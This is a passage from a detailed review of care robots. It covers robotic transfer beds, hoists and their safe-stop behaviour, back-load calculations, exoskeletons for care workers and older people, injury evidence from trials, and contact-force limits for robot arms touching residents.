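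The seat and bed then tip her back together. If one got far ahead of the other, the mismatch would drag on the skin of her back and hips. A controller prevents this by comparing the angles of the seat and bed and adjusting the seat's speed. In tests with motion-capture cameras, the bed lagged slightly at first and then caught up.

The sheet pulls the woman up the mattress at 2.3 cm per second. As her legs cross from the chair to the bed, the worker watches them and lifts or straightens them so that a trailing foot doesn't catch.

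The person makes the return journey feet first. The control screen displays a reminder to clear away the blankets, which could otherwise move with the sheet. The person must be lying in the middle of the bed, because the system cannot roll her over or move her sideways. If she is off-centre, the worker may have to pull her to the middle by hand, which requires the kind of effort the machine was built to avoid.

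Satpute and colleagues showed 18 wheelchair users and 18 carers a video of the prototype. Most liked it, but nine mentioned the lack of trunk support and nine mentioned the need to position the legs. The wheelchair limits the system to people under 159 kg, although the bed could take 272 kg.

### When a lift stops halfway

Pressing the emergency stop on a factory machine usually cuts the power, which makes everyone nearby safer. Cutting the power in the middle of a lift may not protect the person being lifted, who needs a safe stop, which is a halt that leaves them supported. Whether a machine can provide one depends on what holds the load when the motor is off.

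ugo's *For your safety*, a support page for two mobile robots that are not care machines, gives a neat example. When someone presses the emergency stop on the larger robot, its lifting unit stays at the same height. On the smaller one, the telescopic pole loses its support and falls under its own weight.

Lifting machines can prevent such a fall in several ways. A hydraulic hoist holds its load as long as the valve stays shut and the seals don't leak. Many electric hoists use a screw with a shallow thread, which a motor can turn but a person's weight can't. A geared motor may run backwards under load unless a brake engages. Wu and Shino had this problem with a prototype that raises a person on a motorised seat. Its power supply had no protection against the voltage produced when a person's weight drives the motor backwards, so in the mode where the worker and the motor lift together, they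 tested only raising the person, not lowering them.

Ordinary care equipment can also fail to support a person. In February 2021, the raised back section of a care bed suddenly dropped and injured a user in their 80s, according to the health ministry's list of serious product accidents. The cause was still under investigation when the entry was written.

When a lift stops, it must keep holding the person up, and someone must then get them down. The association describes a person who was using a gantry lift alone when it stopped and left them suspended. The battery had worn out, and nobody was keeping track of when to replace it. Many manuals require a carer to operate the lift, but this person had limited home-care hours and also wanted to live independently. The association recommends that anyone who has to use a lift alone should at least have a way to call for help.

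If a machine stops mid-transfer, how long the person can wait depends on the machine. A well-fitted sling is uncomfortable but may be bearable for some minutes. Someone half-standing in a stand-assist device is worse off, because her legs are tiring and she may faint. The worst time for the powered bed system to stop is while the backrest is out of the way, because the worker has to prop the person up until it moves again. A legged humanoid carrying someone in its arms would have an extra problem, because it would need power just to keep its balance.

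Designers provide a second way down or a second source of power:

- A hydraulic hoist needs no electricity to descend. The worker opens the valve by hand, slowly, after checking that there is a bed or chair underneath.
- Many electric hoists have a manual release on the mast or lifting arm. It lets the person's weight bring the arm down gradually with the motor dead. Staff have to know where it is, and they will rarely have used it.
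- Backup batteries allow the worker to finish the movement. The powered bed system has two for power cuts. Letting go of its button only pauses the transfer, and the worker can press again to continue.

A&D tells users to check before a lift that the battery has enough charge, the hand control works and the emergency stop cuts the motor. Its lift doesn't run while charging, so plugging it in would not help lower a person if the battery ran out mid-lift. The company's guide also includes instructions for resetting the emergency stop after pressing it by accident, which are useful to know before anyone is in the sling.

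### The load on the worker's back

Leverage matters as much as weight. Suppose a worker takes 30 kg of a resident's weight with outstretched arms, 0.4 m in front of the base of the spine. The worker is also leaning forward, so that 40 kg of upper body acts 0.25 m in front of the same point. Each weight has a turning effect, or moment, equal to its mass times gravity (9.81 m/s²) times its distance:

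(30 × 9.81 × 0.4) + (40 × 9.81 × 0.25) = 118 + 98 = 216 newton-metres

The back muscles have to balance this moment while acting only about 0.05 m behind the spine's pivot, so they must pull with 216 ÷ 0.05, or about 4,300 newtons. That pull squeezes the discs between the vertebrae with a force well above the commonly used NIOSH limit of 3,400 newtons.

| What the worker is doing | Moment from the resident (Nm) | Moment from the worker's own body (Nm) | Force in the back muscles (N) |
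|---|---|---|---|
| Taking 30 kg at 0.4 m | 118 | 98 | 4,300 |
| Taking 30 kg at 0.25 m | 74 | 98 | 3,400 |
| Leaning the same way while a machine takes the weight | 0 | 98 | 2,000 |

Lifting courses teach holding the resident close because it reduces the force to about the limit. This leaves no margin if her knees buckle and the load rises from 30 kg to 50 kg. At a distance of 0.4 m, a load of about 18 kg is enough to reach the limit.

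The machine cuts the force by more than half. The remaining 2,000 newtons come from the worker's own leaning body, so bending over a bed for several minutes to fit a sling is still tiring.

The real load would be somewhat higher in every row, because the calculation leaves out sudden movements and the direct downward push of the worker's upper body and the resident, which adds a few hundred newtons. The formula that Wu and Shino used includes this push. It multiplies the forward-bending moment by 20, the same as dividing by 0.05 m, and a twisting moment by 23. A twisting moment from turning with a resident therefore loads the spine slightly more than an equal forward-bending moment from leaning with her.

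In a test of the motorised seat, the load fell to the limit or below for everyone doing the lifting except one professional carer, who had started to pull forcefully while the seat was rising. A machine can protect a worker's back only if the worker lets it do the lifting. The test involved two professionals and four students, with students playing the residents. It measured strain on the person helping but did not measure harm to the person being lifted.

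### Trials of speed and strain

Satpute and colleagues compared their powered system with the hand-cranked hoist in 2024. Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 40 with no experience of transfers used both machines in a balanced order. They made four transfers with each machine, two in each direction, moving a member of the research team who weighed 73 kg.

Transfers took 144 seconds on average with the powered system and 526 with the hoist. The slowest transfer with the powered system lasted 170 seconds, while times with the hoist ranged from 368 to 820. The helpers also bent forward less with the powered system, 28 degrees instead of 52. They spent far less time bent more than 20 degrees, although the paper reports this as 8 seconds against 282 in the results and 21 against 238 in the discussion.

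The comparison puts the hoist at a disadvantage because fitting a sling takes skill and the helpers were new to it. The same paper cites earlier research in which a transfer with a floor hoist took 289 seconds on average. The powered system would be about twice as fast as that, rather than nearly four times as fast. For a worker who moves 15 people before breakfast, the transfers would take about 36 minutes with the powered system, 72 minutes with a hoist if the worker is experienced, and over two hours with a hoist at the novices' pace. To achieve the 36-minute time, a home would have to buy a matching bed and chair for every resident.

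Nobody frail took part, so the trial could not measure harm to residents. The researcher in the wheelchair could presumably lean forward when asked and keep their legs straight. A resident with dementia might do neither, and the task would then take longer than 144 seconds. The novices' mistakes with the hoist are the closest the trial comes to evidence about safety, and they suggest that a machine with fewer steps gives people fewer chances to make mistakes.

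The commercial bed it was based on, which works with a manual wheelchair, has been tried in people's homes. Satpute and colleagues report that both wheelchair users and their carers felt they used much less physical effort after six weeks, but mention no injury count.

Jung, Jeong and Kwon (2024), in *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain*, studied 22 Korean care workers with an average age of 62 and more than ten years in the job. The workers moved a mannequin by hand and with an electric mobile hoist, which the study calls a transfer robot. With the hoist, activity in their back muscles fell from 44% of the maximum to 12%. Among the 18 workers who still felt pain when using the hoist, average pain during transfers fell from 2.4 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale.

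However, the time rose from 4.5 minutes to 14.7. Both figures are long for a single transfer and probably include preparation. The workers used the hoist on only one day and got faster with each of three attempts, so the gap might well narrow with practice. But those who finished sooner tended to use their back muscles more, which suggests that some of the benefit could disappear when staff hurry.

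The study was not randomised, and the workers knew when they were using the hoist, which could have influenced their pain scores. Jung and colleagues used a mannequin, so they measured strain on workers but could not measure injury or fear in the person being lifted. Seven of the 22 workers chose safety in use as what most needed improving in the hoist, more than chose anything else.

There is much less evidence on the Hug. *Introduction of the Hug Transfer Support Robot* (Morita, Morita and colleagues, 2024) describes a single case, a 90-year-old woman with a broken thigh bone who was becoming too weak to live at home. Her family found caring for her less of a burden once they had the machine, but she was also having physical therapy.

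Laboratory studies of lifting equipment in general have found similar results. *Effectiveness of Safe Patient Handling Equipment and Techniques* (Fray and Davis, 2024) reviewed 57 biomechanical studies, most of medium quality, and found only four in which equipment or training made some measure of strain worse. It is safe to conclude that lifting machines reduce the load on the back during a lift. These studies don't show whether the machines prevent injuries over months of ordinary work, when staff may not use them.

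### Do lifting programmes prevent injuries to staff?

Hegewald, Berge and colleagues (2018), in *Do Technical Aids for Patient Handling Prevent Musculoskeletal Complaints*, searched for studies comparing health care workers given lifting equipment with others. They found 11 among 9,554 titles, and only one was randomised. Four had results similar enough to combine, and in these the rate of injury claims was 22% lower after the equipment arrived, with a margin of error from 10% to 32%.

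The reduction would be worthwhile if real, but Hegewald and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. Hospitals often gave the equipment to the units with the most injuries, where the rate might have fallen anyway after a bad year. Most studies used compensation claims, which miss injuries that workers do not report. Many programmes also introduced training, sliding sheets or new lifting rules, so the reduction cannot all be attributed to the machines.

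The results of the randomised trial, by Yassi and colleagues, are difficult to interpret. Nine hospital units were divided into three groups. Claims rose from 5.1 to 7.6 per 100,000 paid hours in the group that continued as usual. They fell from 6.3 to 5.3 in a "safe lifting" group, which relied mainly on small aids, and from 9.3 to 6.1 in a "no strenuous lift" group. The "no strenuous lift" group had the largest fall, but it also started with the highest rate, and a year later its rate was only about 20% below that of the group that continued as usual. Yassi and colleagues reported no statistical test of these differences. Only the "safe lifting" group had significantly less back pain.

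Evidence from care homes is scarcer. One study in the review, by Evanoff and colleagues, covered 36 units in and around St. Louis that received lifts, five of them in long-term care. Claims in those five were 29% lower afterwards, adjusted for the trend among other staff, but the margin of error ranged from a 51% fall to a 3% rise.

Larger reductions in injuries and compensation claims come from studies with weaker designs. *Interventions to reduce work-related musculoskeletal disorders among healthcare staff in nursing homes* includes an American programme covering 11,603 workers, which combined lifts with training and maintenance. Compensation claims fell by 11% in the first year and 14% in the second. *The Effect of Interventions on Preventing Musculoskeletal Injuries Related to Nurses Work* includes a programme in long-term care after which handling injuries fell by about 60%. That study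 had no control group, so other changes in those homes could have contributed.

One reason for the modest results in the controlled studies is that staff do not always use the lifts they are given. In another of the St. Louis studies, researchers fitted counters to the lifts and found that staff used them less than expected at the start, and even less after three months. *Physical and Psychosocial Work Environmental Risk Factors for Back Injury* found that Danish hospital workers often lacked the equipment they needed when they hurt their backs, and that they were more likely to be hurt the more transfers they made each day.

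A Dutch study in the review by Hegewald and colleagues raises the possibility that hoists shift some of the strain from nurses to relatives. After home care nurses received 40 hoists, the average number of lifts they logged fell from 35 to 21. The share with back pain in the past year fell from 74% to 64%, but rose slightly among nurses without hoists. The researchers suspected that relatives were using the hoists to do some of the lifting when no nurse was there.

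This research includes little data on residents. The review by Hegewald and colleagues covered only workers' pain and injuries, so its 22% figure does not show whether residents fell more or less often. The uncontrolled long-term care study collected ratings of patients' comfort and safety, but a resident may feel secure in a sling that is attached incorrectly.

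## Exoskeletons for care workers and for older people

An exoskeleton adds some force to the wearer's own movement, whereas a hoist takes over the lifting. The Japanese company Cyberdyne makes its HAL suits both for care workers and for patients learning to walk again, but the risks of these two uses are very different. A worker who wears a back support could do the job without it and can take it off if it hurts, and the device does not support the resident being lifted. An older person who wears a walking device bears its force on her skin, joints and bones, and can fall if it malfunctions.

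### How a back support relieves the spine

A back support does part of the back muscles' work when the wearer leans forward. It presses backwards on the chest or shoulders and on the fronts of the thighs, which helps the wearer straighten at the hips.

Passive supports have no motor. *Objective and subjective evaluation of a passive low-back exoskeleton* describes one called the Paexo Back, which the wearer puts on like a backpack. Bending down loads a spring-like energy store, straightening up releases it, and a knob adjusts the strength. The device returns no more energy than the wearer puts in by bending. It also resists every bend, even when the wearer is only picking up something light. The Muscle Suit, a Japanese product, uses artificial muscles that the worker pumps up with air before starting.

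The HAL Lumbar Type is a powered support. Electrodes on the skin pick up the electrical signals that accompany a movement, and motors then add turning force at the hips. It weighs 3.1 kg, has five levels of assistance and runs for about four and a half hours on a charge.

Suppose a support supplies 30 newton-metres (Nm) of torque. The back muscles act about 0.05 m behind the spine's pivot, so they can pull with 30 ÷ 0.05 = 600 newtons less, and the force squeezing the discs falls by about the same amount. In the earlier example, a worker who took 30 kg of a resident's weight with outstretched arms needed about 4,300 newtons of muscle force. The support would reduce this to 3,700, which is still above the 3,400-newton limit. If the worker held the resident close, the force would fall from 3,400 to 2,800. For a worker leaning over a bed with empty arms, it would fall from 2,000 to 1,400, the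 largest proportional reduction of the three.

A support of this strength is therefore more useful to a worker who spends ten minutes bent over a bed than to one who catches a falling resident. Its 30 Nm offsets about 7.6 kg held 0.4 m away. If the resident's knees buckle and the load jumps from 30 kg to 50 kg, the extra moment is 78 Nm, more than twice what the support supplies. The suit's weight also cancels some of the benefit. If all 3.1 kg hung as far forward as the worker's upper body, it would add about 150 newtons, but in practice much of it rests on the hips.

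### Back supports in daily use

*Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* (Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2021) studied workers in two Japanese nursing homes that had used suits every day for more than two years. One home had Muscle Suits and the other had a HAL. Observers shadowed each worker through a day shift and noted once a minute what the worker was doing and whether they were wearing a suit.

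| | Muscle Suit home | HAL home |
|---|---|---|
| Suits and residents in the units observed | 3 suits, 59 residents | 1 suit, 9 residents |
| Total time worn per day | 131 minutes | 129 minutes |
| Share of the wearers' working time | 19% | 17% |
| Share of transfers and toilet visits done with a suit | 44% | 46% |

The last figure for HAL comes from the paper's table of counts. Its text gives 34.6%, which does not match them.

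Workers wore the suits for less than a fifth of their shift, mostly for heavy work. Nearly three-quarters of wearing time was spent on direct care, and use peaked in the early morning, when workers got residents up and took them to the toilet. Managers had assigned particular workers to wear the suits on this round. The homes shared their suits by timetable, which helps explain why workers still did more than half of transfers without one. Maintenance took only about five minutes a day.

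Workers rarely wore the bulky Muscle Suit at meals because they found it hard to sit down in. But HAL wearers spent 22% of their time in the suit helping residents to eat, because some residents needed a worker to sit leaning forward for long periods.

Kato and colleagues selected these homes for their long use of the suits, so the findings come from successful cases. Their paper cites a survey of 1,347 Japanese facilities for older people that found only 7.6% had introduced wearable suits, and more than half of the suits were not in effective use. All 18 workers in the Muscle Suit units felt that it reduced the physical burden, as did two-thirds of those who answered about the HAL. The study did not measure back pain or injuries.

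In a German study, *Ambivalent acceptance of active exoskeletons in long-term care*, Hofstetter, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave the HAL Lumbar Type exoskeleton to staff with back pain in three care homes that had not used it before. For 90 days, the staff were asked to wear it for heavy work, mainly in the morning and evening. Their average pain on a visual scale was 3.2 in the two weeks before the trial and 3.3 during it. The researchers could not match the scores to individuals, so some workers may have improved while others got worse.

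Half of the 30 recruits did not complete the study, but not necessarily because they rejected the suit. Eight had no time for the questionnaires or forgot them, three had long illnesses, two changed jobs, one lost the documents and one withdrew consent. Nobody recorded how long anyone wore the suit, so it is impossible to tell whether it failed to reduce pain or staff hardly used it. The study also had no comparison group, and the participants' back problems were mild at the start, which left little room for improvement.

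The interviews with nine workers are more informative. They said the suit helped with tasks such as getting up from a crouch after putting on a resident's compression stockings. One said it worked well for lifting a crate of water but less well with a patient. The frame made workers wider, and in small bedrooms one kept bumping into things and had to twist to avoid getting caught. Twisting is bad for the back, which the suit was meant to protect. Others complained of heat, the weight on their shoulders and the time it took to adjust the straps. Workers who seldom used the suit forgot which button to press.

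No worker reported an accident or near miss to the research team, but Hofstetter and colleagues did not monitor for them systematically and warn against treating the lack of reports as evidence of safety. They also collected no data from residents. A frame that knocks against furniture could presumably also knock against a resident's thin skin when a worker holds the resident close.

*Practical applicability and effectiveness of passive, back-support exoskeletons in logistics and care* (Sieber, Voß and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of supports without motors. Random assignment would provide the fair comparison that the German study lacked, but participants will know whether they have a support, which could influence how much pain they report. For now, the case for back supports in care homes rests mostly on mechanics and workers' opinions, whereas the evidence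 for hoists, though weak, includes comparisons of injury claims.

### How a walking device follows a step

Walking exoskeletons for older people often act at the hip. Sensors measure the thigh's angle and speed, and a controller uses these to estimate where the leg is in the step. A motor then helps pull the leg forward as it swings, or push it back while the foot is on the ground and the body passes over it. A late push can work against a leg that has already changed direction.

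The WIM, a Korean hip device, weighs 1.6 kg and uses a single motor for both legs. One motor is enough because the thighs move in opposite directions during walking, so it can help one forward and the other back with equal torque. *Feasibility and Effects of a Gait Assistance and Gait Resistance Training Program* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lists three levels of assistance for the device, with peaks of about 4, 5 and 6 Nm. The WIM can also resist the wearer's leg movements with up to 4 Nm of torque to build strength.

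Six newton-metres is a small torque, about what it takes to hold a 1.5 kg bag 0.4 m from a joint. It can make each step a little easier but cannot hold up someone whose legs give way. The WIM has no motor at the knee, the joint most likely to buckle. Some hip devices have no motor. The one in *Walking with a Passive Hip Exoskeleton and Wearables* uses a spring at each hip and weighs about a kilogram.

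Larger leg exoskeletons have motors at the hips and knees and can move paralysed legs through whole steps. Their users often start a step by shifting their weight, so an accidental shift can start one too. An early version of one device, the Ekso, had contact sensors on the crutches to help trigger steps, but they malfunctioned so often that the maker removed them (He, Eguren and colleagues, 2017, *Risk management and regulations for lower limb medical exoskeletons*). HAL's medical version combines electrical signals from the leg muscles with measurements of joint angle and force to estimate how much help the wearer needs.

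A small hip device for walking and a motorised frame for a paralysed person pose very different dangers. Most of the injury data below come from the more powerful machines.

### Trials with older people

Cho and colleagues tested the WIM with people aged 65 to 90 living in the community. Participants walked for 40 minutes twice a week for six weeks, on paths, slopes and stairs. The device assisted them throughout the first three weeks and added periods of resistance from the fourth. Thirty people signed up, and the 23 who finished had an average age of 76.

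Their normal walking speed rose by an average of 0.15 metres per second, as did their fastest safe speed. They took 0.6 seconds less to stand up from a chair, walk a short course and sit down again, and their leg muscles became stronger. These are useful gains, but the study had no control group. People who walk for 40 minutes twice a week might well speed up without a robot, and some do better on a test because they have taken it before. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the manufacturer, WIRobotics.

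The paper reports 97.8% attendance, but only for the people who finished. Attendance across all 30 recruits could have been as low as 75%. The seven who left gave reasons including falling behind the group and feeling overwhelmed by the exercise. A care home would learn most about how the device suits weaker walkers from the people who could not keep up.

Many frail people could not have joined the trial. Participants had to be able to walk alone for more than 30 minutes, and the trial excluded people with certain heart conditions or a high risk of falling because of severe dizziness and a recent fall. *Ultra-lightweight robotic hip exoskeleton with anti-phase torque symmetry*, another study of the WIM, had nine healthy participants with an average age of almost 79 and excluded anyone who needed one-to-one care. The Japanese homes that Kato and colleagues studied generally take people who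 need help to stand up and walk, so hardly any of their residents would have qualified for either trial.

Other results from healthy older people are mixed. *A State-of-the-Art of Exoskeletons in Line with the WHO's Vision*, a 2024 review, summarises four studies. Twelve training sessions with one device were associated with better walking scores and less time sitting, and a four-week exercise programme improved scores on a test of balance, walking and standing up. An ankle device that could assist or resist movement was associated with faster walking, particularly at top speed, which rose from 1.38 to 1.59 metres per second. But four weeks with a powered hip device made no significant difference to daily step counts, so people who walk better in a test may not walk more at home.

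Comparison with ordinary training is a harder test for these devices. *Efficacy of Wearable Exoskeleton for Gait Recovery in Patients With Stroke*, a randomised trial at several centres, compared four weeks of exoskeleton training added to conventional gait training with conventional training alone. The exoskeleton group did not recover walking ability any better, and three months later a similar proportion of each group could walk independently. Leg function may have improved somewhat more in the exoskeleton group. The patients were in the first months after a stroke, so the result does not settle what a hip device does for frail people, but it shows how much of an apparent gain can come from the training rather than the device.

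Another useful comparison is with a dummy device. In *Walking with a Passive Hip Exoskeleton and Wearables*, 23 people over 65 walked on a treadmill with a spring-loaded exoskeleton, with a dummy version and without a device. This separates the effect of the springs from the effect of wearing something on the hips. The same design could also work in longer trials of powered devices.

The WIM programme did not include falls among its measures, and six weeks with 23 people would have been too little to show a difference. Faster walking may be associated with a lower risk of falling in general, but a device that encourages unsteady people to walk further also gives them more chances to fall.

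### How a worn device injures its user

The most detailed review of harm from walking robots, *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2020), covers large, stationary machines in rehabilitation clinics. It includes 50 studies with 985 participants. All but 14 were patients, most often people with spinal cord injuries or strokes. Typically the patient either walked on a treadmill in an overhead harness while a powered frame moved their legs, or stood on moving footplates.

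Eighteen of the studies reported adverse events, with more than 169 related to the devices:

| Type of harm | Events | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Skin and soft tissue | More than 96 | Redness, broken skin, bruises, discomfort from the harness |
| Muscles, joints and bones | 40 | Muscle pain, joint pain (mostly in the knee), one fracture |
| Circulation and related symptoms | 21 | Sudden rises or falls in blood pressure, giddiness |
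| Other | 7 | Headache, fear, a feeling of being trapped |
| Not described | 5 | |

Only three events were severe: a broken shin bone, an open skin wound and a tendon injury. At least 73 were mild and 50 were moderate. For the other 43, the original studies gave too little detail to judge.

A device can move a leg only by pushing on it through a cuff or strap. This puts pressure on the skin and the vessels beneath it, and can also cause shear, which drags the skin sideways over the deeper tissue. Bessler and colleagues linked at least 42 events to cuffs and straps and at least 50 to harnesses. One patient with thin, flaky skin could continue training after staff wrapped the legs in soft polymer sheets and elastic bandages. In two other patients, both young, wounds opened next to the edge of a nappy. These cases are relevant to care homes because many residents have fragile skin and wear incontinence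 pads.

A simple exoskeleton hinge turns about a fixed point, but a human knee's centre of rotation shifts as it bends, so the two become misaligned. If the centres are 2 cm apart and both joints bend by 60 degrees, the cuff and the leg shift relative to each other by 2 × 2 cm × sin 30°, which is 2 cm. The cuff has to slide over the skin, stretch it or press harder on the leg. If it cannot slide, the frame may force the knee in a direction it does not normally move. This is a good reason to fit the exoskeleton carefully, although no adjustment makes a simple hinge match a knee exactly.

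In a clinic, an overhead harness catches a patient who falls, but someone walking freely in an exoskeleton has only crutches or a helper, or no support at all. A paper by He and colleagues describes tests of an early Ekso in which a tether stopped several falls, some of them caused by software errors or an accidental loss of power. Exoskeletons respond to a power failure in different ways. The ReWalk, made for people with paralysed legs, sinks slowly towards a sitting position, which is little help unless there is a chair behind the user. The Ekso and the Indego lock the knees and leave the hips free. This keeps a standing person up but could be dangerous if the power fails while one foot is in the air. Neither response guarantees a safe stop, so the user still needs a helper close enough to hold them.

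Standing up in a device can lower blood pressure enough to make a person faint, just as standing up from a bed can. In a study of HAL soon after a stroke, cited by He and colleagues, four of 22 patients had a marked drop in blood pressure on sitting or standing, and one of them left the study. In the review by Bessler and colleagues, the blood pressure changes all occurred in more severely affected patients, which suggests that people who cannot walk alone, as is often the case for frail residents, are at greater risk. Many exoskeleton studies did not measure blood pressure, so they could have missed drops that did not cause fainting.

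Between 8% and 13% of the participants in Bessler and colleagues' review had an adverse event. This range is not a reliable estimate of a typical user's risk, because the review excluded studies that did not say whether adverse events had occurred and included case reports written to describe an injury. Results also varied widely between devices. One treadmill system had 57 events, mostly mild discomfort, among 22 users, while another had nine among 301. The researchers who used the first system may have asked about even minor aches.

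The figures also apply poorly to older people. Participants averaged about 42 years old in the studies that reported adverse events and 53 in those that reported none. One study of children and adolescents accounted for 31 of the 40 injuries and pains in muscles, joints and bones. An 85-year-old could have fewer sore muscles than a child who trains hard but be much more likely to break a bone.

### Fractures without a fall

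The fracture in Bessler and colleagues' review happened without any obvious accident. A patient with partial paralysis had completed 18 half-hour sessions in a treadmill robot and reported knee pain at the start of the 19th. A scan showed a break at the top of the shin bone. The patient's bones turned out to be thin, but not thin enough to have ruled out the training.

He and colleagues list two fractures from exoskeletons that walk freely and class both as results of misalignment, though the evidence for the cause is less definite than that. In the first, a ReWalk user had a hairline crack in an ankle bone, possibly because the joints did not line up. In the second, a user of the Rex exoskeleton broke bones in both legs. The manufacturer thought the probable contributors were the user's osteoporosis, a muscle spasm that had knocked the ankles and knees out of line, and ankle braces that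 had restricted the joints.

Both users had spinal cord injuries and did not feel the damage. They finished their sessions, noticed later that day that their legs looked wrong, and had X-rays the next day. Most frail older people would feel a break at once. A resident with dementia may feel it but be unable to explain what hurts, and staff might mistake her distress for dislike of the device and continue the session.

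Later trials have added fractures of the heel bone:

- In *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* (2018), one participant broke both heels after two practice sessions and one training session. An experienced physiotherapist had screened everyone beforehand. The study suggests fragile bone and the force of the heel hitting the ground as possible causes.
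- In *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation* (2022), a participant who had no feeling in the legs broke a heel bone. The participant had trained with the exoskeleton and was about to start with leg braces, and the researchers could not determine when the break happened or which device was involved.
- In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (2024), two people had fractures linked to the exoskeleton while first standing and stepping. Neither had fallen. The X-rays suggested that the heels might already have been broken, so the researchers added foot X-rays to the screening, and no further device-related fractures occurred.

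The most practical lesson from the veterans' trial is that a care home would need to check residents' bones before their first exoskeleton session, because ordinary loading can injure someone with weak bones even without a fall or a fault in the machine. Two fractures are too few to prove that the X-rays made the difference. Staff would probably find many residents with osteoporosis and would have to decide how much bone thinning is too much. He and colleagues found no agreed threshold among exoskeleton trials.

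The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, listed nine risks of powered leg exoskeletons, including falls, skin damage, blood pressure changes, burns, battery failure and user error. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications* reproduces the list. To these, He et al. added fractures not caused by falls and unknown long-term effects.

### Comparing the risk with other ways of walking

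An injury count is more informative when researchers also report one for an alternative. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* (2025) compared the ABLE exoskeleton with ordinary leg braces in people with spinal cord injuries, who trained with both. There were 17 adverse events per 100 sessions with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces. Seven events with each device involved the skin, and the researchers attributed one of these to the exoskeleton and four to the braces. The trial is small, but it reports harm relative to use and shows that simple equipment can hurt people more often than a robot.

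Serious events were also about as common in both groups of the veterans' trial. After randomisation, 12 of 78 people in the exoskeleton group had at least one, compared with 14 of 83 who had standard care. People with paralysis often fall ill or get hurt for other reasons, so a count from the exoskeleton group alone would have made the device look far more dangerous than it was. A count without a comparison group would mislead in the same way for frail residents.

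Most studies do not allow such a comparison. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* (2021) found that only 36 of 87 studies gave information on adverse effects. Only one reported falls, in three patients. Two fell when starting to walk with crutches, and a programming error caused the third to fall while standing up. In many of these trials, a therapist stood beside the user and would have prevented some falls that could happen at home.

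More recent reviews include more patients but do not fill the gap. *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) covers 38 studies of wearable devices for the arms and legs. Most harms were mild, such as red skin, tired muscles and local pain, and they tended to appear when people first put on a device or trained harder. Leg devices caused more varied problems than arm devices, including knee pain, blisters and bruises. The studies still used different methods to check for harm. *Smart exoskeleton-assisted rehabilitation after fracture surgery* (2026) covers an injury common in frail older people, but it found so little research on fracture patients that it took much of its safety evidence from studies of neurological conditions.

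The trials' entry rules make their results even harder to apply to care homes. A review by He and colleagues examined 28 registered trials of leg exoskeletons, mostly in people with spinal cord injuries. Of these, 79% excluded people with stiff or restricted joints, 75% had a rule about skin problems, 71% about bone health and 64% about mental state. Where trials set a minimum score on a common 30-point test of memory and thinking, it ranged from about 17 to 26. No trial used a measure of fall risk to decide who could take part.

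## Robot arms and humanoids that touch the body

Staff strap an exoskeleton to its user before it moves, so they can check where it will press. A robot arm has to reach the body by itself and touch it gently, even if the person moves. A feeding arm touches the mouth for a second or two per bite, while a humanoid carrying someone to a wheelchair supports her whole weight under her back and thighs until she is in the seat.

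### How an arm limits contact force

The arm needs a way to measure force. Many arms have a sensor in the wrist that registers any push or twist on the tool, and some also measure the torque in each joint. A wrist sensor can't detect the robot's elbow leaning on someone, which is one reason to cover an arm in pressure-sensing pads.

The controller then determines how hard the arm pushes. An ordinary industrial arm is very stiff, so a small deviation from its planned position makes it push back hard. Under compliant control, the arm behaves more like a soft spring:

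force = stiffness × distance from the planned position

If a person being fed by a robot leans 3 cm towards the spoon, an arm with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre pushes back with 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kg. An arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre pushes back with 6 newtons.

However, a soft arm is bad at lifting. Peiros, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical Twins* that this kind of control, called impedance control, can reduce a robot's strength for transfers and moving limbs. Holding up 25 kg takes about 245 newtons, and the soft arm in the example would sag more than a metre before it pushed that hard. The controller can add a constant upward force to carry the load, but only if it has a good estimate of the weight.

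Most designs also stop the arm when force exceeds a threshold, but the arm keeps moving until the stop takes effect. If that takes a tenth of a second, an arm moving at 50 cm per second travels another 5 cm, while one moving at 5 cm per second travels another 5 mm. A threshold therefore protects people much better when the arm is slow.

If a robot arm has pinned someone's hand to a table, stopping may leave the hand trapped, while backing away would free it. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes collision experiments that tested both responses on an arm with sensing pads. A robot that is carrying someone can't back away without dropping them, so it needs a safe stop, as a hoist does.

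### Limits designed for accidental collisions

Factory robots that work beside people must keep contact forces below published limits. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, these limits come from research at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults to find the force and pressure at which pain began. The limits are at least twice as high for contacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one. The 2025 revision of the main standard for industrial robots kept these values. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that accidental contact must not exceed the onset of pain, and that even slight injuries are unacceptable.

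Engineers have to convert a force limit into a speed limit. The usual model has two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them to represent soft tissue. The spring is most compressed at the moment when both masses are moving at the same speed. The highest safe speed before impact is then:

v = (F ÷ √k) × √(1/m₁ + 1/m₂)

Here F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the tissue, m₁ the effective mass of the robot and m₂ that of the body part. With a limit of 300 newtons, a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre, a robot mass of 4 kg and a forearm mass of 2 kg, the robot may hit the forearm at up to 1.3 metres per second.

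This assumes the forearm can recoil. If it is against an armrest, the 1/m₂ term disappears and the safe speed drops to 0.75 metres per second. If the robot then keeps pressing, the lower limit for sustained contact applies, which would cut the speed to about 0.38 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues note that the standard's formula does not cover body parts that cannot move away, and they recommend the stricter calculation for them. The stricter calculation suits care homes, where a resident often has a mattress, headrest or armrest behind the part the robot touches.

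The people in the pain experiments were very different from care home residents. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact* tested 40 men and found that pain began at average forces of 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the body part. The study accepted only people aged 19 to 59 and excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma or a past stroke. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* measured impacts on 37 adults aged 19 to 32.

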